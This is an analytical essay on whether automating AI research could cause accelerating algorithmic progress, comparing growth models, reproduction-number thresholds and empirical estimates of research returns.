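*growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)*

If C is constant, the only thing on the right that changes is A, and its exponent is λ − β. Since r is λ/β, there are three cases:

- If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates.
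- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially.
- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises and progress slows.

Comparing supply with requirement gives the same threshold. When A doubles, the effort that the loop supplies also doubles. The effort needed to keep the growth rate steady multiplies by 2^(1/r), which is 1.70 if r is 1.3 and 2.69 if r is 0.7. In the first case the loop supplies more effort than steady growth needs, and the surplus makes progress faster. In the second it supplies too little. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r and the one here have different values but cross 1 together.)

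### A run on each side of the threshold

The table shows six doublings of A for r = 0.7 and r = 1.3, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. Effort and work are relative to the first doubling.

| Doubling of A | Effort supplied | Work needed, r = 0.7 | Months, r = 0.7 | Work needed, r = 1.3 | Months, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2nd | 2 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
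| 3rd | 4 | 7.2 | 21.7 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 4th | 8 | 19.5 | 29.3 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 5th | 16 | 52.5 | 39.4 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| 6th | 32 | 141 | 53.0 | 14.4 | 5.4 |

The time for each doubling is the work needed divided by the effort supplied, times 12 months. All six doublings take about 14 years if r is 0.7, six years if r is 1, and about four years if r is 1.3. A lower λ with the same r would make the pace change more gradually, but the run with r = 0.7 would still slow down and the run with r = 1.3 would still speed up.

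With r at 1.3, each doubling takes about 85% as long as the one before. Those times add up to a finite total even if the doublings never end, so in this model A becomes infinite after about 6.8 years. Real progress would depart from the model before then, for instance because algorithms were approaching their maximum efficiency.

Under the strongest version of the double-exponential claim, the number of doublings per year must grow by a constant factor. In the run with r at 1.3, A doubles once in the first year, 1.2 times in the second, 1.5 times in the third and 5.2 times in the sixth. The yearly number rises by 19% at first and by 86% between the fifth and sixth years, so it eventually grows faster than the claim requires. Effort is proportional to A, so it also ends up growing faster than a double exponential. If r stays above 1, a requirement for double-exponential growth in optimisation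 power is therefore not an obstacle in itself, because the loop supplies more than that.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If r is 0.7, the sixth doubling takes less than four and a half years when the gains feed back into research, compared with 141 years if effort had stayed at its first-year level. Automation could also raise the pace at the outset, even if progress did not accelerate afterwards. Forethought expects that, soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If effort jumped 100-fold and λ were 0.5, progress would immediately become ten times as fast, then slow down if r were below 1. Ord makes a similar point about danger, noting that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress each year, whether or not the growth rate kept rising.

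The threshold of 1 also depends on compute staying fixed. If compute grows exponentially, a loop with r below 1 settles into exponential growth instead of slowing down. With r at 0.7, A would eventually double about 2.3 times for every doubling of compute. Better AI may also help pay for that compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop alongside the technological ones, and growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The condition on the combined loops is much easier to meet than r above 1 on a fixed stock of chips, but meeting it involves building factories and data centres, which takes longer.

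### If each unit of efficiency costs twice the last

The loop does far worse if difficulty rises in the way that the double-exponential claim needs, with each unit of A costing twice as much effort as the last. Suppose that A starts at 1, that the next unit costs one unit of effort, and that the loop supplies A units of effort per period:

| Efficiency reached | Periods with effort fixed at 1 | Periods with the loop |
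|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 9 | 255 | 39 |
| 17 | 65,535 | 4,423 |

The feedback cuts the time to reach 17 by a factor of about 15. But each further unit still takes nearly twice as long as the last, so A grows roughly as the logarithm of time. Ord's table of growth rates has a similar entry, in which progress slows exponentially as A rises, giving the same logarithmic growth. When the effort needed doubles with each unit, the growth rate of A halves with each unit gained, so the loop is below the threshold from the start.

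Yudkowsky attributed an argument of this kind to people who expect an "intelligence fizzle". If returns are logarithmic, an AI that invests an amount of work *w* in improving itself gets back log(w). In an early version of his paper, he wrote that if the AI keeps reinvesting its returns, they form the series log(w) + log(log(w)) + log(log(log(w))) and so on, which he described as converging very quickly.

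Readers pointed out that this series breaks down. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the terms are 4.61, 1.53, 0.42 and −0.86, and the next is undefined because a negative number has no real logarithm. The revised paper instead uses the sequence log(w), log(w + log(w)), log(w + log(w + log(w))). For w = 100 this gives 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65, so it does settle quickly. However, each step adds only the latest return to the original 100, as though the AI had discarded the earlier ones.

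A more faithful version, which came out of the same discussion, keeps every return. If y is the total invested so far, then:

*dy/dt = log(y)*

Starting from 100, the return per round rises from 4.6 to about 6.5 after 100 rounds and about 9.0 after 1,000. The total grows without limit, a little faster than it would with no reinvestment but much more slowly than an exponential. Most of the original conclusion, that reinvesting the gains barely raises the return, still holds after the correction, but the calculation no longer suggests that progress stops.

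This is the same model as the one in which each improvement takes twice as much work as the last. In that model, A is the logarithm of all the work done so far (apart from a constant), and the loop does A units of work per period, so total work grows at a rate equal to its own logarithm. The fizzle therefore depends entirely on whether A, the quantity that determines research effort, really does grow as the logarithm of total work. Logarithmic gains on another measure, such as a chess rating, don't show that it does.

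### The threshold as a product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to state the condition in a way that doesn't require complete automation. If a 1% increase in an input raises an output by 0.5%, the elasticity of the output with respect to the input is 0.5.

They draw the process as a network of causes and effects, with an elasticity on each link. To find the strength of a feedback loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. They then add up the strengths of all the loops that lead from A back to the rate at which A improves. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even if human labour and compute don't grow.

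The simplest version has two loops. In one, A directly affects how hard the next improvement is to find, which has an elasticity of 1 − β under the Jones law. In the other, A raises the capabilities of AI systems, which then do more research. If research is fully automated and E = C × A, this loop has an elasticity of λ. With λ at 1, the totals are:

| | Direct effect of A (1 − β) | Effect through AI research (λ) | Total |
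|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.3 | 0.23 | 1 | 1.23 |
| r = 0.7 | −0.43 | 1 | 0.57 |

The total is the exponent of A in the equation for the closed loop, so the condition is the same as r above 1. Cunningham and colleagues then rearrange it into three factors:

*return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of AI capabilities to A > 1*

The return to research is r. When E = C × A, the other two factors multiply to 1, so the earlier threshold depended only on r. In a real company, they may well multiply to less. Suppose people and AI systems each do half the research, their efforts add up, and AI effort rises in proportion to A. A 1% increase in A then raises total effort by only 0.5%. If r is 1.3, the product of all three factors is 0.65, well below the threshold of 1. AI would have to supply more than 77% of research effort before progress accelerated on its own.

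This form lets researchers try to measure each factor separately, without assuming that the factors are constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect that some may fall. More capable AI might add less and less to research if people's judgement is still needed to choose which ideas to pursue, or if experiments run short of compute. With too little good data, better algorithms could also produce smaller gains in capability. Progress could then pass the threshold, accelerate for a while and slow down again.

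They also separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones have to be part of the loop. AI systems might therefore keep getting better at optimising training code, which is easy to test, while improving much more slowly at work where good results are hard to recognise. That would count as self-sustaining acceleration of A, but would be a smaller event than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests.

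### When many weak researchers don't add up to a strong one

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to counting all research effort in a single unit. If doubling the number of researchers is always as good as making each one twice as productive, then enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same objection applies to E = C × A, which treats enough copies of a weak AI system as a substitute for a stronger one.

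Tadepalli's model keeps the Jones law but divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can improve in two ways:

- *Efficiency* is how much a unit of compute gets done on the tasks that AI can already do.
- *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all.

Each has its own measure of returns. The lower of the two determines the long-run result, so progress accelerates indefinitely only if both are above 1.

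If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold everything back. Even unlimited AI labour on the other tasks can raise total research output only so far. The limit depends on how easily more work on one task can replace work on another. If such substitution is fairly difficult (an elasticity of 0.5), the limits are:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum research output, relative to people alone |
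|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |

The maximum is more than double at 50% automation because people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which then get twice as much human labour each, and because the automated tasks no longer limit progress. For the maximum to keep rising fast enough, the share of tasks that only people can do has to keep shrinking quickly, but it never has to reach zero. In this model, progress can therefore accelerate indefinitely even if AI never automates research completely.

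As AI becomes more capable, it can take on more tasks, but without efficiency gains the company has to cover all of them with the same chips, so each task gets less compute. Total research effort can never exceed the human labour plus the AI labour that those chips supply. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, as population growth increases the number of human ones, and without those gains the number of AI researchers is fixed.

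To do more research on the same chips, a company needs AI systems that get more done per unit of compute when they run. Training with less compute doesn't provide this unless the gain carries over to running the systems. If each doubling of training efficiency raised output per chip by a factor of only 1.41, an r of 1.3 would in effect be 0.65.

Ord thinks that E = C × A, if anything, understates what could happen, because it counts only efficiency, and AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli's objection seems more important for now. Lim and colleagues found that agents training a model almost never changed their strategy, even when it was failing. A thousand copies of such an agent would probably all make the same mistake, and using better kernels to run another thousand would not help. Ord's point matters more once AI can do nearly all of the research. Neither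 Tadepalli's two conditions nor the simple threshold accounts for the compute needed for experiments or for training successors.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if it is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

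*reproduction number = χ · a / σ*

- **a** is the gain, or how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- **χ** (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment, and reaches the next system.
- **σ** (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.

If the number is above 1, a small extra improvement now leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades from cycle to cycle. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so under the Jones law with full automation, a is λ and σ is β. If no gains are lost, χ is 1 and the reproduction number is r. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at a closely related condition.

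Burtsev's version explicitly accounts for gains lost between one system and the next. If r is 1.3 but only 70% of the gain gets through (χ = 0.7), the reproduction number is 0.91 and the loop is below the threshold. An agent may find improvements that nobody has time to check, or that fail at full scale. Such losses are plausible given how many steps OpenAI lists between an idea and the main training run. Burtsev notes that χ can still be high in a company where people review everything, if they do it efficiently, and can be low in a fully automated company whose results often fail evaluation.

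The model also separates the speed of progress from its tendency to accelerate. In the model's simplest form, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up development without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that the loop is above the threshold, and a loop that has just crossed it may look ordinary. Burtsev acknowledges that extra compute could also raise χ by letting a company test more of its agents' ideas, so the separation is less clean in practice.

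Yudkowsky had used the first nuclear reactor to illustrate a similar distinction. In 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. This was slow enough for Enrico Fermi's team to control because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that appeared after a delay. If the reaction had reached 1.0006 without those delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reproduction number determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how long each cycle takes.

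A reproduction number above 1 may not last. In Burtsev's main scenarios, a given approach to AI has a limit, and σ rises steeply as capability nears it. In one scenario, the reproduction number peaks only slightly above 1 and falls below it well before AI reaches a level that stands for general human-like competence. AI still reaches that level after 12.9 years, compared with 24 without feedback. In another, the number never reaches 1, but feedback shortens the time to a higher level, which stands for superintelligence, from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose the parameters to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates aren't forecasts. The scenarios do illustrate that feedback can speed up progress even if the reproduction number never reaches 1, and that a brief period above 1 can have lasting effects.

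Burtsev also treats several companies as a network. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.8 units of further improvement there and 0.3 at the other. Each company is below the threshold by itself. But if both start with 100 units, each ends the next cycle with 80 of its own and 30 from the other, or 110 in total, so the network is above the threshold. An estimate of r from a single company could therefore miss part of the feedback. The size of that part depends on how much the leading companies learn from each other, which they try to limit by keeping their methods secret.

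### Double-exponential growth as a result

According to the claim about training algorithms, the loop would need double-exponential growth, but other writers have predicted that the loop would produce it, the best known being the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book on the singularity, derives double-exponential growth for computing.

Kurzweil starts with two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Together they make knowledge grow exponentially. He then adds that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to both computing power and resources:

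*growth rate of knowledge = constant × resources*

Since resources grow exponentially, so does the growth rate, and knowledge grows as a double exponential.

In Kurzweil's model, exponentially growing inputs are enough for double-exponential progress, whereas the claim about training algorithms is that even exponential progress needs double-exponentially growing inputs. They differ because Kurzweil assumes that new knowledge never gets harder to find, which corresponds to β = 0 in the Jones law. If β is positive and constant, exponentially growing effort produces only exponential progress. If difficulty rises much more steeply, as when each improvement takes twice as much effort as the last, the same effort produces roughly linear progress.

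Kurzweil supports the model with the history of computing. By his account, computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he was writing. Shortening doubling times show that growth over that period was faster than exponential, but they aren't enough to show that it was double exponential, because the run with r at 1.3 has them too. He rejected curves that reach infinity at a finite date mainly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. That is a good reason to expect such a curve to fail eventually, but a double exponential would also exceed any finite limit, though later.

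He also gives a second derivation, based on networks. If each user of a network of *n* people gets a benefit proportional to log(n), the whole network is worth n × log(n). Adding a similar term to the growth of knowledge, W, gives:

*dW/dt = W + W · log(W)*

The solution is again a double exponential.

Ord studies nearly the same equation for self-improving AI:

*dA/dt = A · log(A)*

Here the growth rate of A is log(A), so it rises by a fixed amount each time A doubles. A grows double-exponentially but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. This can't happen under the Jones law with a closed loop and fixed compute, where growth is exponential or slower if r is at most 1 and reaches infinity in finite time if r is above 1. Ord argues that this sharp division comes from the modelling choice to raise A to a fixed power.

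He suggests that the equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. He thinks this is possible, but even a small fishing-out effect, or duplicated work, could push growth back below a double exponential.

### When growth reaches infinity

Ord gives a general test for whether A becomes infinite at a finite date. Let f(A) be the speed of progress when efficiency is A. A small gain in A takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives:

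*total time = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity*

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at that time, provided that f(A) is always positive. If the total is infinite, A never gets there. It is easier to see how this works by looking at successive doublings. The table starts from A = 2 and counts the time for the first doubling as 1:

| Speed of progress, f(A) | Time for doublings 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total time for all doublings | Growth of A |
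|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | Infinite | As the square of time |
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Infinite | Exponential |
| A · log(A) | 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 | Infinite | Double-exponential |
| A · log(A)² | 1, 0.33, 0.17, 0.10 | 2 | Infinite at a finite date |
| A² | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 2 | Infinite at a finite date |

In the third row, each doubling is quicker than the last, but the doubling times shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Squaring log(A) makes the sum finite. Ord notes that any power above 1 would do the same, so double-exponential growth lies very close to the boundary between infinite and finite sums.

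By this test, growth can reach an infinite value at a finite date (a singularity) without being hyperbolic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a common simplification when it states that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. Growth is hyperbolic when f(A) is A raised to a fixed power above 1, as in the last row. With f(A) = A · log(A)², A also becomes infinite at a finite date, but along a different curve, which Ord shows is faster than any hyperbola. These results all come from continuous equations, in which each improvement speeds up research immediately, whereas real systems have to wait for the next training run.

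The condition applies to the whole climb, so observing part of it can't confirm that the condition holds. Even if r measured 1.3 all the way from A = 1 to A = 1,000, the loop could still stall at 10,000, and a loop that measured 0.9 over the same range could in principle pass the threshold later, after a breakthrough. Ord concludes that an estimate above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion, and that it matters how the estimate has been changing as A rises. Measurements of AI progress are also rough, while the model's behaviour is extremely sensitive to r near the threshold. Values of 0.95 and 1.05 lead to completely different futures in the model, but telling them apart might take many more years of data than AI research has produced.

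## Estimating the returns to research from data

Several groups have tried to estimate r from past progress in software, all by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. Most of their central estimates fall between about 0.8 and 4, so they don't settle whether r is above or below the threshold of 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest version has three steps:

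1. Measure how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, grows each year.
2. Measure how fast each research input grows, and average these rates, weighting each input by its share of research spending.
3. Divide the growth rate of A by the average growth rate of the inputs.

OpenAI is a convenient example because some of its spending is public. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of the organisation's work on the subject, includes a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that calls for better evidence on self-improvement. They give rough figures for OpenAI since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022:

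| | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2.3 times | 1.23 | 33% |
| Computation | 3.7 times | 1.88 | 67% |
| Weighted average of inputs | 3.2 times | 1.66 | – |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 1.59 | – |

Dividing 1.59 by 1.66 gives an r of 0.96.

The spending shares are uncertain, but they hardly affect the result. If computation's share were 59%, r would be 0.99, and if it were 75%, r would be 0.93. The growth of A matters far more. If A had grown tenfold each year instead of threefold, r would be 2.

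Spending shares are reasonable weights if a company spends its money well. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, such a company moves money between staff and chips until an extra dollar buys the same amount of progress from either. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. If the company spends badly, the shares reflect only its beliefs about each input's value. A full calculation would also include the computation used to run AI systems that do research, but no company publishes what it spends on this.

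The division gives r only while A grows at a steady rate. Under the Jones law, the growth rate itself changes as follows:

*proportional change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of effort − β × growth rate of A*

If the growth rate of A is constant, the left side is zero, and A's growth rate divided by that of effort equals λ/β, which is r. After a sudden change in effort, A takes time to catch up, and until it does, the ratio can be far from r. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, so r is 1, and that A is growing by about 10% a year when effort starts to triple every year. The ratio would be 0.23 after one year, 0.47 after two and 0.96 after five.

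This may not matter much for the recent past. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate that the gap halves within months when inputs grow as fast as they have in AI. But self-improvement could make the problem worse by abruptly changing how fast effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

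### How fast efficiency has grown

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models released between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only gains in pre-training.

Whitfill and colleagues used another method to arrive at a factor of about 3.5 a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, models differ in size but were trained with nearly the same algorithm. Comparing models within a family therefore shows how much extra computation lengthens the tasks a model can complete. Whitfill and colleagues combined this relationship with the overall growth in task length to estimate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

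In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho put the figure for all of training at about tenfold a year. This is a judgement based on several earlier estimates, and he joked that it might depend on what he had eaten for breakfast. The ranges that he lists are very wide:

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth of A per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
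| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3.5 times | 2 to 40 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

Several sources agree on a lower figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

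The ranges are wide partly because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use. Some researchers pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the computation needed to reach it falls, but they often have only a few models to compare. The comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 shows a fivefold saving in a month. Taken literally, this would mean that the computation needed falls by a factor of 244 million in a year.

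Statistical models use the data more fully but need stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues' model, for example, treats all companies as having equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill argues that this could greatly distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of their estimate.

Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such rapid progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold progress each year would make its training about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two models' designs aren't different enough to make that plausible. Much of the gain may have come from better training data. Some of it may also be an accounting effect, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for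 3% of the computation, not counting the computation that went into the larger model.

A company can use better data in a self-improvement loop. But if progress came from buying more data from human experts, AI systems might not be able to continue it just by doing more research.

### What the 700-fold fall measures

Cunningham and colleagues describe a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. This figure seems easier to interpret because it concerns one fixed target. Figures for cost are similar, but they include the effect of cheaper hardware.

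Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's account of the cost of training GPT-2, which in 2019 took a week on 32 chips and cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests with three hours of training, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, but he was also using much newer chips. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of a given amount of computation fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing out this fall in price leaves a gain of about 55-fold, or 1.8-fold a year.

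The same analysis uses the GPT-2 speedrun to measure progress with data and model size held fixed. Contestants have made training about 30 times as efficient as it was in the starting program, which resembled GPT-2's original training. That is a gain of 1.6 times a year over the seven years since GPT-2. Better data, and better use of it, might add another factor of ten, for a total gain of about 300 times, or 2.2 times a year. The factor of ten is rough because it comes from one benchmark and the smallest version of GPT-2. For the largest version, it was only three or four.

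The same record can also support different rates, depending on the dates chosen. Contestants made all of these gains in less than two years, at a rate of more than sixfold a year. The slower figure is probably more sensible, because many of their ideas came from research done since 2019.

GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply progress of about 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 2.5 times for the largest. The figures for GPT-2 may therefore be accurate for small models but too low for leading ones.

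### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers have to match figures like these with a record of research effort. The best record Epoch AI found was for the chess program Stockfish, whose volunteer developers test every proposed change publicly. Using the number of tests as the measure of effort, Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is weak evidence that r is below the threshold of 1, which is only a little more than one standard error above the estimate.

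Other fields lack such detailed records. For four of them, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years, and it measured effort by counting the authors of relevant papers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects the results and adds a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Measure of effort |
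|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | Authors of papers |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Authors of papers |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Authors of papers |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | Authors of papers |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Programming jobs and computing degrees |

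For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI says none of its estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1. It gives the most weight to chess, where the data are best. All of its estimates are much higher than those for the US economy as a whole, which are around 0.25 to 0.32.

The last row of the table deserves the least weight. Forethought divided a typical 28% annual gain in efficiency by 7% annual growth in US programming jobs and computing degrees. But few programmers work on inventing better algorithms, so research effort may have grown at quite a different rate.

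The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision estimate measures the computation needed for training, while the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much experience a system needs. In a loop where better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers, the relevant measure is how efficiently finished systems run.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought adjust the estimates upwards for two reasons. Improvements in post-training and in the software around a model multiply the gains from better pre-training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't show up as savings in computation might raise it by up to another factor of two. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4. They then reduce this to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had a growing supply of computation.

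These adjustments are reasonable in direction, but their sizes are guesses. The first might also require a change to the measure of effort. If the output includes gains from post-training, the effort has to include the many people companies have hired to work on it.

### Problems with measuring effort

Counts of papers or staff are poor measures of research effort. A count of papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses an idea that owes much to computer vision: residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. Counting only the staff of leading companies misses academic research, which the companies use freely. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. Company headcounts also include salespeople and lawyers, and they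 give a new graduate the same weight as an experienced researcher.

Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty in chess, where it isn't clear whether to count the effort of people who work on the best chess programs or of everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster when a field is new, because it starts small, so counting only that group gives a lower r. Erdil and colleagues also report that, in many realistic cases, no available measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Effort obviously has some effect, so this result mainly suggests that the measures are bad or the records too short.

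Computation is a bigger problem because it grew rapidly every year alongside the workforce, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributed. In the figures for OpenAI, crediting all the progress to staff would give an r of 1.3, while crediting it all to computation would give 0.85. Whitfill and colleagues' main model takes the extreme case in which computation for experiments is the only input, so extra researchers, human or AI, don't help. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Whether such an explosion is possible therefore depends heavily on how well labour can replace computation, which is a separate question from how large r is.

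Growing computation may also have inflated the measured growth of A. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains they studied came from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both changes increase with scale, so once researchers had made them, bigger training runs kept increasing the measured gain without any new discovery. Ho concludes that past estimates give too much credit to research effort. He thinks his higher figure for A makes an explosion more likely and this dependence on scale makes it less likely, and overall he came to consider an explosion less likely than before.

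Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the dependence on scale may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because their companies kept building larger clusters. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. This is plausible, but it means past data are a poor guide to how productive that search would be.

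### A power law or a steeper rise in difficulty

A constant r means that A follows a power law. One version of the double-exponential claim instead assumes that each further unit of A takes a constant multiple of the effort the last one took. In that case, exponentially growing effort would add only about the same amount to A each year.

Gains of constant size are hard to reconcile with the record since 2012, even if the true growth rate was much lower than threefold a year. At threefold a year, A would have risen about 177,000-fold by 2023. If A had tripled in the first year and then gained the same amount every year, it would have risen only 23-fold. A very gentle rise in the research needed for each unit would still fit the record, because progress would look like a power law with r close to 1 until the increases had compounded.

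Forethought supports the power law with evidence from other technologies. The costs of solar panels and transistors have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, for decades and over several orders of magnitude. Across the economy, research effort and income per person have both grown exponentially, though income has grown more slowly. Forethought admits that this evidence is mostly indirect. Experience in making solar panels isn't the same as research, and income depends on much besides new ideas.

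There is little direct evidence on whether r changes over time, because most estimates use one average rate of progress for the whole period. The detailed history of the chess engine Stockfish includes a sudden jump in playing strength in 2020, when developers added a neural network. Returns could therefore diminish steeply within one approach and recover when researchers find another.

There is no clear sign that progress in AI training has begun to slow. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes that gains in the GPT-2 speedrun have recently sped up, and Ho's figure for 2026 is higher than the older estimates. But Ho's figure covers more of the training process than those estimates do, so the difference doesn't establish that progress has accelerated.

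### A calibration with current AI systems

Even a reliable value of r would not show whether the loop is accelerating today, because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to estimate all three factors in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the product of the factors to be above 1.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Two of the factors come from existing data:

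- **Return to research.** They take both A and the research inputs to triple each year, so r is 1.
- **Response of capabilities to A.** Across past models, each doubling of training computation went with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that a doubling of A has the same effect.

They have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capabilities, so they calculate how strong the response would have to be. With r at 1, research effort has to double each time A doubles. Each doubling of A adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic would meet this condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

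They then estimate how research effort actually responds to A. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from around that time did not conclusively find that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling A multiplies research effort by about 1.5, but it would need to double. The product of the three factors is about 0.56.

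Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from engineers' own impressions. A gain in people's productivity also overstates the gain in research, which needs computation as well as labour. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

Other uncertainties could push the answer the other way, and the largest is again the growth of A. If the inputs triple each year, the response needed depends on it as follows:

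| Growth of A per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.43 | 36% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The comparison between 15% and 9% is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold AI research is on. With Ho's tenfold figure, the estimated 9% would be enough, but that estimate is probably too high, and inputs may also be growing faster than assumed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on computation is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, although some of this pays for serving customers. If inputs quadrupled each year while A tripled, the response needed would rise to 19%.

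The trend is easier to judge. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to strengthen as AI improves, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average since early 2025, so the latest models may already add more than that per point. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In an analysis of the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, listed in Epoch AI's index of software research, the share of working days on which contributors added very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

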